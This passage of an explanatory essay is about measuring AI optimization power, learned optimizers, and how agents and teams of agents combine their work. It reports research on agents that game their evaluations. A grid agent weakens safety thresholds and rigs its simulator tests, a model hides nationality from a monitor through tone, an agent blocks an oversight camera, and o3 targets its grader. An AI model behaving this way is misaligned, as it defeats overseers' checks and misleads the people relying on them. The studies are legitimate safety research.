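| The pharmacy moves to the end of another route | Goes to the new pharmacy | Goes to the old one |
| A new door opens a shortcut through an operating theater | Drives through the theater | Stays in the corridor |
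| Builders leave a hole in the usual corridor and open a detour | Takes the detour | Drives into the hole |

The robots had the same score before the changes, and we can't predict from that score how either would respond to them. Neither robot is always safer. The one that searches is dangerous when its objective leaves something out, such as the patient in the operating theater, and the one that learned the turns is dangerous when those turns no longer fit the building.

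Someone who thinks danger depends on the amount of optimization could reply that the difference in how the robots work becomes a difference in amount if we score them over many situations. If the pharmacy is equally likely to be at the end of any of the 1,024 routes, the robot that searches averages 10 bits, while the one that knows a single route averages about 0.01.

But a third robot could learn all 1,024 routes from recordings. It would also average 10 bits, and it would still stay out of the operating theater. Its score would differ from the searching robot's only if we included the new door among the situations, and to do that we would already have to know which changes to worry about.

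### Scoring outcomes or actions

Another way to keep the first robot out of the theater is to change what its objective scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls an objective consequentialist if it evaluates only outcomes, and deontological if it evaluates actions. Developers use a deontological objective when they train a system to imitate what people did.

The paper returns to its example of a coding agent that manages an energy grid. The proxy rewards the agent for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. If only outcomes count, this scores well until there is a catastrophic blackout. If the objective instead scored each change by whether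 a careful engineer would have made it, loosening the thresholds would score badly no matter how few outages followed.

A system can pursue either kind of objective equally hard. If one in a million possible code changes gets the top score under each objective, an agent that finds such a change exerts 19.9 bits of optimization in both cases. But the change may disable the grid's protection under one objective, while under the other it is something a careful engineer would do.

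The drawback of scoring actions is that designers may not know which actions are right. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can reward an agent for curing it but can't supply examples of the right actions. Most of the hoped-for benefits of superintelligence depend on it doing things people don't know how to do.

Some objectives fall between the two kinds. For example, a supervisor might score an action by predicting whether it will lead to good results. This encourages the system to account for the future effects of its actions, though its reward does not depend on what actually happens.

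### Short planning horizons

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this intermediate approach. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the current reward plus later ones:

r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains the agent to maximize only

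r(i) + A(i)

where A(i) is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing the action's results. An agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

MONA is a method meant to prevent multi-step cheating, where an early action sets up a reward for a later one. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current reward and the overseer's approval, for instance by making a bad action look good.

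Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. An automated grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured reward was lower.

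In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh, but as an extremely low margin when the same applicant was English. The monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

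The third setting was a simple grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with the second box and then push both in. Agents became more likely to do this as the researchers had them optimize over more steps.

This is the clearest evidence that a single amount can hide an important difference. The researchers calculated the agents' policies directly instead of using trial and error, so each agent fully optimized its own objective. The objectives differed only in how far they extended into the future. But if we score all the agents by total reward, the one that blocks the camera earns up to two points instead of one, and we could equally well say that it optimized more.

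Short horizons prevented the cheating only when approval didn't depend on real results. A variant of the loan task replaced the overseer's judgment with the outcome of a decision by a fixed copy of the model. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy.

MONA also can't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns memorized answers. It doesn't remove long-term plans that a model has picked up in some other way. And it would probably rule out strategies like AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for 2025 systems. Their tasks for language models had only two steps, so it's unclear how well the results apply to agents that work for hours.

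### Whether varied training favors reward-seeking

The variety of a model's training may also affect what kind of optimizer it becomes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and aiming for that.

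The idea is that training spreads whatever tends to accompany high reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. If attempts become more common in proportion to their reward, and nothing else changes them, the equation is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

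Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts earn 0.8 on average and the others earn 0.6, so the overall average is 0.64 and the covariance between the trait and reward is 0.032. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.05, so the trait rises from 20% to 25% of attempts after one round. This can happen even if the reward formula doesn't include the trait. In a small simulation in the same paper, traits that merely accompanied good actions spread, and traits that accompanied bad ones became rarer.

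*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, explains why variety might matter. In its simplified model, each attempt relies on either reward-seeking or a skill specific to the task. Both improve with practice, and practice on one task may also help with others.

Suppose a system gets 1,000 rounds of practice. With one task, a skill specific to that task can be practiced in all 1,000. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 tasks, each task-specific skill gets at most 10, but a reward-seeking skill that carries over perfectly between tasks can still get 1,000. Greater variety therefore favors reward-seeking if reward-seeking carries over better than the alternatives.

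The post assumes that training continues until nothing changes, so it doesn't hold computing power fixed. It finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed for it to win. It also assumes that task-specific skills and reward-seeking skills don't help each other, which it calls probably unrealistic. A commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, without being reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore favor useful general skills at least as much as reward-seeking.

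The post suggests testing the model on small language models deliberately made more likely to think about the grader. Researchers would first train on single tasks to see how quickly reward-seeking spreads and how well it generalizes. They would then train on larger sets of tasks to see whether it becomes dominant from a lower starting level.

To test the prediction about fixed computing power, researchers could train copies of one model for equally long on 1, 10 or 100 tasks of similar difficulty. They could then measure reward-seeking on new tasks, for instance with the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3. If the copies with more varied training were no more reward-seeking than the others, this would count against the prediction. The researchers would also have to check that those copies hadn't just become generally more capable.

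The o3 result doesn't show whether variety or amount matters, because the two weren't separated. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The training of o3 and Olmo 3 may have differed in length, variety or something else, so the different results don't show which of these matters.

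### Which disagreements are about words

Two people can agree about what each robot will do in every situation and still disagree about whether the robot that searches "optimizes more" than the one that learned the turns. Their disagreement is about words, because it depends on which situations they think the score should cover. The same is true of the agent that blocked the camera, which either optimized more or optimized for longer-term rewards, depending on how we score it.

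A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected that agency and optimization power are not independent under any reasonable definitions. This objection is hard to assess without definitions. If optimization power means producing unlikely good answers, a system could have a lot of it without being an agent. If it means steering the world toward a goal despite obstacles, it is already close to what most people mean by agency.

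Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that researchers should choose the terms that best help them understand, predict and align language models. By this standard, reporting both a system's planning horizon and what its objective function scores is more useful than combining them into one quantity, because developers can change each separately.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about facts. Both thought it might be possible to build a superhuman theorem prover that didn't pursue goals in the outside world. Ngo expected that similar systems could also do a lot of science. Yudkowsky thought science was more dangerous than theorem proving because it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. Better terminology wouldn't settle whether an AI can become very good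 at designing experiments without also becoming good at planning for other purposes.

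## Is it the training process, the model or the agent system that optimizes?

Any of the three can do the optimizing, and a score for the result doesn't show which one did. Suppose a chess program plays the only winning move out of 32 legal moves. A random choice would find that move one time in 32, so the program scores 5 bits on the improbability measure. The move could have come about in three ways:

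- The program's neural network memorized it, because the same position came up in training.
- The network found it by searching ahead within a single calculation.
- Outside software called the network thousands of times, trying out moves and using the network to rate the resulting positions.

The network and the outside software together form an agent system, which is a model plus the software, tools, memory and other models through which it acts. As with the two hospital robots, the programs all get the same score but would behave differently if something changed. Someone worried about them would also have to limit different things for each one.

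| Source of the move | In a new position | If the operator now wants to lose | What to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Plays well only if the position resembles one from training | Still plays to win | The training data |
| Search inside the network | Finds a good move if it looks far enough ahead | Still plays to win | The network's size, or training that rewards looking ahead |
| Outside software | Finds a good move, and better ones with more time | Looks for losing moves after a small change to the software | The number of calls to the network |

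### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for the first two cases. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and it is called the base optimizer. If training produces a network that also searches in this way, that network is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

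By this definition, a network that has only memorized moves isn't an optimizer, even though training optimized it. Hubinger and colleagues compare such systems to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but which doesn't search for anything itself. If software outside the network searches for the move, the whole program is an optimizer, but the network isn't necessarily one.

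A learned optimizer can have a different objective from the one used in training. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for red objects would earn full reward. In a building with blue doors, it would search just as competently but go to red objects instead of doors. Evolution is a looser comparison. It selected people for reproducing, but people make their own plans, and some plan not to have children.

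To explain when training would produce a learned optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues divide optimization power between the two levels. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behavior. Training applies P bits in total. It takes f(x) of them to produce a network that can do x bits of search in each situation, and the rest go into tuning the network's habits. Training has to spread this tuning over all N situations, but the whole of the search is available in each one. The total for each situation is

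(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

If P is 10,000 and producing x bits of search takes x² bits of training, then with 10 situations the best x is 5, and habits contribute about 998 bits to each situation. With 100 situations, search contributes 50 bits and habits contribute 75. With 200 or more, all the training goes into producing search, which contributes 100 bits. More variety favors learned optimizers, for much the same reason that it favored reward-seeking in *Physics of RL*.

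Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It adds the two kinds of bits as if they never overlapped, but if training has already taught the network the winning move, finding the same move again by search adds nothing. They also take P to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps, which makes it more like a measure of effort than of results. Habits such as protecting the king are useful in many chess positions, so training doesn't have to divide its bits so thinly among positions.

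Variety may not be necessary. The same paper points out that a list of every turn in one long maze takes more space to store than a general method for solving mazes. If training favors compact solutions, it could produce a general maze solver from a single long maze.

One objection to the definition is that it seems to exclude humans, since presumably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective for the rest to maximize. This would be awkward because Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example of learned optimizers.

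The other objection is that a system can learn the wrong goal without searching. In a game where keys open chests, a small network might learn to move toward the nearest key. This would work well if keys were scarce in training, but if they were later plentiful, the network would keep collecting them and neglect the chests. Højmark and colleagues mention a real case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and people could see what had gone wrong without finding a search procedure inside it.

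The definition still helps separate the three chess programs, but it shouldn't serve as a test of which systems are dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

### Whether reward becomes the target

A model that pursues a goal may not be pursuing the reward used to train it. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but that this doesn't make reward the model's goal. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot gets better at spotting trash and carrying it to the bin. It may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to press it. If the robot plans ahead to get rid of trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing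 it could change the robot's goal.

Turner also rejected the argument that training must produce models that care about reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything else that accompanies reward, such as getting trash into bins. *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, a model could earn full reward by following a memorized table of good actions, without representing reward.

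The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* contrasts this view with that of the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms to consider. A system does optimize for reward if it predicts how much reward each plan would bring and then carries out the plan with the highest prediction. Turner mainly discussed algorithms that adjust a model's behavior directly, without such predictions.

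Language models complicate the argument because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore already produce thoughts about its grader, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen them. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model could come to seek reward.

One way to test whether a model aims at reward, or was only shaped by it, is to tell the model that the reward has changed. A model that aims at reward should change its behavior at once, while a model that was only shaped by reward should behave the same until someone retrains it. The experiments on o3 tested something close to this by changing what the model believed about its grader, and the later versions responded more strongly.

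Two of the o3 versions also took tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. They mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of attempts and aimed their final actions at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one attempt, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

This is evidence against the idea that reward never becomes a target, but most cheating on tests doesn't show that a model is seeking reward. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a model might have learned a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without ever reasoning about how its work is scored. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The same model can also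 aim at the grader in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation, so whether it seeks reward may depend on how it is used.

### Looking for search inside networks

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network able to play chess well without outside search would plausibly have to learn something like a search of its own. Researchers have since looked inside such a network, the one used by the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines the network with outside search, but the network alone is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

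Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected which move was best but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran the stronger network on the original position while replacing its internal activity for one square with the activity from the changed position. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, that square's activity contained information the network was using.

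The square where the player's next piece would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing the activity at that square in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Among the less relevant squares, the equivalent drop for whichever one had the largest effect was from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. The component contains 4,096 numbers that control how much information passes between pairs of squares. Setting the one relevant number to zero did much more damage than setting all the others to zero. A simple classifier could also read the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The classifier shows only that the information was present, but the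 other two experiments show that the network used it.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the network's look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the signal there was weak. The network also considered alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other. Considering alternatives is closer to search than following a single line, but how the network looked ahead depended strongly on the type of position.

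A network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then fail to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles for which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers favored safe moves and the right move was usually a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened this preference by adjusting the network's activity, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

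So even in the second kind of chess program, we can find search inside the network without knowing how much of the program's play depends on it, because habits from training can override the search.

Experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, provide more evidence that networks can learn to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used classifiers to read a network's plans for where to push each box, and found that altering these plans changed the network's behavior. When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually replaced a bad plan with a better one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly made an agent form and carry out worse plans. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* that agents with no built-in planner also developed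 implicit planning in a simulated world where they had to find food.

The evidence for language models is more limited. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a classifier can detect in a model from information that affects the model's output, since only information that affects the output shows that the model is using a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies this stricter standard to five sizes of the open model Qwen-3. One task was to complete a sentence like "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" over "a" requires planning ahead to the word "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently.

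In rhyming verse, even the large models kept track of the rhyme they needed but didn't choose the earlier words of a line to prepare for the last one. They did prepare this way in prose when the researchers adjusted their internal activity to favor a particular word. *What's the plan?* (2026), which also used such adjustments, reports implicit planning in a wider group of 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The results may differ partly because the adjustments can show that a model is able to work toward a word the researchers chose, but not that it chooses such words for itself.

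These experiments concern plans a few words long. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) argues that models show less planning in use than their training should in principle make possible. Larger models could still make long plans, particularly since they can write them down.

### The same model in a stronger system

Written plans make it harder to separate the model from the agent system. A language model's network runs once for each word or part of a word, and a simple program feeds the result back in for the next run. When a reasoning model tries several approaches in its written notes before answering, the search takes place over thousands of runs. Most people would say the model did the searching, but someone who examined only a single run of the network might not find the search there.

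Extra thinking time can help a model a great deal up to some point and very little after it. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 98% of the time. With a limit of 10 steps, the model never solves the problem. With a limit of 20, it succeeds 67% of the time, and a higher limit helps only if the model uses the extra steps to check its work. Tools can also improve results without changing the model's weights. For example, a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication will make far fewer with a calculator.

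The puzzles that Leela's network got wrong show how little outside software it can take to improve a result. The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of those puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. A simple program that compared the two estimates would have picked the right move in those cases, provided it had some way to include that move among the candidates.

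Extra attempts help only if something can recognize a good answer, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. Their value also depends on how developers trained the model. *MS-TTRL* (2026) describes a pattern from earlier studies in which reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. This may happen because training narrows the range of approaches the model tries.

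In an extreme example, a model before training has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 60% | 60% |

Training raises the model's success rate by 50 percentage points if the model gets one attempt, but lowers it by 40 points if the model gets 100 attempts. Going from one attempt to 100 adds 90 points before training and nothing afterward. We therefore can't say how much optimization the training contributed without specifying how people will use the model.

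### Dividing the credit

A natural way to divide credit is to remove one part at a time and see how much worse the system does. Suppose we test a chess program on 100 positions, with and without training, and with and without outside search.

| | No outside search | Outside search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 5 solved | 20 solved |
| Trained network | 60 solved | 90 solved |

Together, training and search add 85 positions. Removing only the search loses 30 of them, and removing only the training loses 70. These losses sum to 100 rather than 85 because 15 of the positions depend on having both parts and so are counted twice.

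The total can also be too low. If the network has memorized the winning move in some position and the outside search would find it without the network's help, removing either one doesn't change the move, so both get zero credit for a move that scored 5 bits.

Adding the parts one at a time gives shares that sum to 85, but the size of each share depends on the order. Training adds 55 positions if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, while search adds 15 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives training 62.5 and search 22.5.

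Those shares also sum to 85, but they depend on what we count as a part. Suppose we divide the outside search into a program that proposes moves and another that compares them, each useless without the other. The Shapley value then gives training 60 and search 25, although the chess program hasn't changed.

The contributions of different parts are harder to separate in real systems. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of Leela's network that stopped at different layers, and the rating rose from 351 at the input to 2,268 at the output. About 60% of the rise came from the last three layers, but those layers could do nothing useful without the results of the earlier ones.

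Leela's training makes it even harder to separate the network's contribution from that of the outside search. The engine plays games against itself using outside search, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move. The trained network then guides later searches. If we switch off the outside search during a match, the network still benefits from what it learned from earlier searches.

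Removing a part does show how much a particular limit would achieve. An operator who bans outside search in the example can expect the program to solve 60 positions instead of 90, whatever share of the credit belongs to the search. But this figure holds only for the current network. If developers retrain the network on the results of past searches, it may solve many of the other 30 positions by itself, and the ban will then have less effect.

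## Does optimization power add up across agents and institutions?

Optimization power reliably adds up across agents only when their task splits into independent parts that all have to succeed. A thousand agents working on the same problem may achieve only twice as many bits of optimization as one agent, and agents with opposing goals may achieve nothing. We therefore can't work out a group's or company's capabilities by counting its members.

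Shannon required his measure of information to add up across independent events, so a thousand unrelated telegrams of the same length contain a thousand times as much information as one. *Optimisation Measures* suggests that optimization should follow a similar rule and calls sequences of events the most interesting direction to explore. However, it doesn't formulate such a rule, and its six requirements apply only to a single step. There is still no agreed rule.

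Gains in expected utility add up over successive steps if the unit stays the same. If one person raises expected utility from 5 to 6 and another then raises it from 6 to 10, the gains of 1 and 4 add up to the total gain of 5. If we divide each gain by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, the scores no longer add, because the first person's work changes the baseline for the second. When people work side by side, their gains add if the value of the result is the sum of their contributions, as with the harvests from two farms. The gains don't add when two people each build half of a bridge, because the halves are worth much more together than apart.

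### A thousand agents on one task

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 random designs and keeps the best. A random design would be that good about one time in 1,000, so the agent scores about 10 bits on the improbability measure. If 1,000 agents each do this for the same problem, and somebody picks the best of their million designs, the group scores about 20 bits, whereas adding up the agents' separate scores would give 10,000. Each doubling of the number of agents adds only one bit. If the agents are identical copies that all try the same 1,000 designs, the group still scores about 10 bits.

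Now suppose the agents are designing a machine with 1,000 parts, all of which have to work. One in 1,000 random designs for each part works, and each agent finds a working design for a different part. The chance that random designs for all the parts would work is (1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so the group scores about 10,000 bits. Someone who could test only complete machines would need about 10³⁰⁰⁰ random tries to find one that works. The agents need far fewer because they can test each part separately.

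The agents need more than 1,000 tries each, however. An agent that makes 1,000 tries has only a 63% chance of finding a one-in-1,000 design, so about 370 of the 1,000 parts would still be missing. With 10,000 tries each, the agents have a 96% chance of completing the machine.

If agents have opposite goals, their efforts can cancel out. Suppose a room has 1,024 equally likely temperature settings, and one agent wants the hottest while another wants the coldest. Acting alone, either would score 10 bits. If they are equally strong and the room ends up in the middle, each scores 1 bit, which is less than the 1.4 bits that a random setting would average. But the pair could score 10 bits by the preferences of someone who wanted exactly that middle setting. Similarly, two shops that cut prices to win each other's customers may end up with the same customers as before, who now pay less.

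A group can also achieve more than you would predict from its members' separate scores. Suppose a door opens only if two people both press their left buttons or both press their right buttons. The door opens half the time if each person presses at random independently, but every time if they agree to follow the same coin flip. Either way, each person presses left half the time, so someone who watched only one of them couldn't tell the difference.

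| Arrangement | Sum of separate scores | Group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, same problem, different tries | 10,000 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 agents, same problem, identical tries | 10,000 bits | 10 bits |
| 1,000 agents, one part each, all parts needed | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 1,000 agents, one part each, any one part is enough | 10,000 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Two agents with opposite goals | 20 bits | 1 bit by either agent's ranking |
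| Two people pressing matching buttons | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the fourth row, random designs would include at least one working part 63% of the time, so even 1,000 successes earn almost nothing.

Adding scores can also count the same work twice. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since a person can buy a phone instead of designing one. If the buyer and the engineers both get credit for the phone, the total is too high. Yudkowsky noted a similar problem with Deep Blue. Its programmers wrote the program only once, but it had to find good moves in every game. A thousand wins therefore add up to a large score compared with random moves, but to very little if the baseline already includes the program.

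### Losing bits over a distance

Agents usually affect distant outcomes through a chain of intermediate events. In 2022, John Wentworth proved that bits of optimization, measured by KL divergence, can be lost but not gained along such a chain.

Let A be an agent's actions, M₁ the events they affect directly, M₂ the events that M₁ affects, and so on. Let D be the KL divergence between the probabilities with the agent and the baseline probabilities. The theorem is

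D(A) ≥ D(M₁) ≥ D(M₂) ≥ …

The proof calculates the joint divergence of A and M₁ in two ways. Since M₁ responds to any given action in the same way with or without the agent, including M₁ adds nothing, and the joint divergence is D(A). It also equals D(M₁) plus the divergence that remains in A once we know M₁, which can't be negative. So D(M₁) can't be larger than D(A), and the same argument applies to each later link.

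For example, an agent that always presses "on" instead of choosing between "on" and "off" at random produces 1 bit of change at the button. If the wiring reverses the signal 10% of the time, only 0.53 bits reach the lamp. A second link with the same fault reduces this to 0.32 bits.

The theorem limits a group's effect on any distant target to the divergence of all its members' actions taken together. This divergence equals the sum of the members' separate divergences if they act independently, but can exceed that sum if they coordinate, as with the matching buttons.

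The limit depends heavily on the baseline. A video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second receives 36 million bits in an hour. If the baseline is random pressing, a player can make an outcome certain only if random pressing had at least a one in 2^36,000,000 chance of causing it. But if the baseline is having no player, no button would ever be pressed, so a single press makes the divergence infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

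The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't observe its surroundings before it acts. Suppose a button toggles a lamp that is equally likely to start on or off. An agent that presses the button only when the lamp is off always ends up with the lamp on, which is 1 bit of change at the lamp. But it presses the button half the time, as a random presser would, so there are 0 bits at the button. Most agents that people worry about can observe their surroundings, so we can't put an upper bound on their effects by counting only the bits in their actions.

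Even where the theorem applies, a small number of bits can have enormous consequences. One reader gave the example of sending a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. Wentworth replied that the sender would need more bits to choose what the superintelligence aims for. The number of bits therefore limits how precisely the sender can steer the future, but not how much damage the code can do.

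### Firms and markets as optimizers

Some writers think that existing organizations of thousands of people are the kind of powerful optimizer described in AI risk arguments. The 2012 post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations, including their computers, count as intelligences, partly because economists routinely model them as having preferences and partly because they have "a lot of optimization power".

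Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as nonhuman autonomous entities that have done great damage and great good. *The singularity already happened* quotes a similar claim about markets, that profit-maximizing firms have added a lot of value to the world but sometimes harm people and are very good at getting what they need.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence thinks much better than people do. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations come closest to the collective kind, but notes that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

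The main objection is that groups outperform individuals only at some tasks. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different people can work on the wings, engines and controls. But in 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. A company in 2010 could not have played Go much better than its best player.

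The improbability measure shows why size helps little in the second kind of task. The best player among 100,000 randomly chosen employees is about a one-in-100,000 player, or 16.6 bits. The best of eight billion people is 32.9 bits. Each doubling of the staff adds one bit, so the company would have to employ nearly everyone on Earth to be likely to include the world champion.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI, objected that organizations are less versatile than people. A company that builds excellent aircraft may be bad at writing novels. Its members' goals also partly conflict. For example, an executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prosecution, so the company doesn't pursue profit with the combined effort of everyone in it.

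Some of these limits may not apply to groups of AI agents. A company can't copy its best engineer or make its employees think ten times faster, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of its best model and may be able to speed them up. Copies are also more likely than employees to share a goal. But the copies still have to divide the work and exchange information.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

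In the largest of these experiments, using several agents made almost no difference on average. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 configurations, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. Teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the difference ranged from −70.0% to +80.8% depending on the task and the kind of team.

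The largest gain was on financial analysis, where one agent could study news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations. With a coordinator to combine their findings, the average score rose from 0.349 to 0.631. The largest loss was on Minecraft planning tasks, in which each step depends on the one before. The average score fell from 0.568 to 0.170 when the agents worked without communicating. A single agent could make an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team that communicated might give one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although both were already easy to see, and so waste its budget on messages.

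Teams without communication also averaged a 37.0% success rate across all the tasks, compared with 46.6% for single agents. Kim and colleagues deliberately combined these agents' answers without comparing them. The thousand agents in the earlier example scored 20 bits only because somebody picked the best design.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. On one set of business tasks, single agents averaged 62.9%, but teams whose members discussed their answers did 5.6% better. The statistical evidence that extra agents help less when single agents do well also weakened once the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

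Larger teams needed disproportionately more exchanges. According to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, the number of reasoning turns for n agents is about

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The last two figures are extrapolations, since the curve comes mainly from small teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro that relied on discussion did best with fewer.

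*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that the best team size depends on the task and the model. With two models of about 70 billion parameters, performance fell sharply on reasoning tasks such as abstract algebra once teams grew past their best size, but held up better on knowledge tasks such as philosophy. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding agents only lowered performance.

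Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which the paper calls the optimum, but the total kept rising as agents were added. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 60,000 each, for example, the number per agent would fall by 40% while the total rose to 480,000. One likely reason for the rising total is that eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to communicate, while 32 form 496. The comparison of team sizes didn't measure quality, so it doesn't show that eight agents did the best work.

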